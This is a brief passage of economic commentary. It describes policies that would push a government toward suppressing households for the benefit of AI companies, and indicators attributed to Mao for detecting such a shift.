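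A government would come closer to suppression if it taxed wages to pay for data centres, or made households pay more for electricity so that AI companies could pay less. Mao suggests watching for high unemployment alongside strong growth, a falling household share of GDP, and rising profits from sales between businesses. A recession can cause high unemployment and an ordinary investment boom can lower the household share, so these signs would be stronger evidence if they appeared together and lasted for years.
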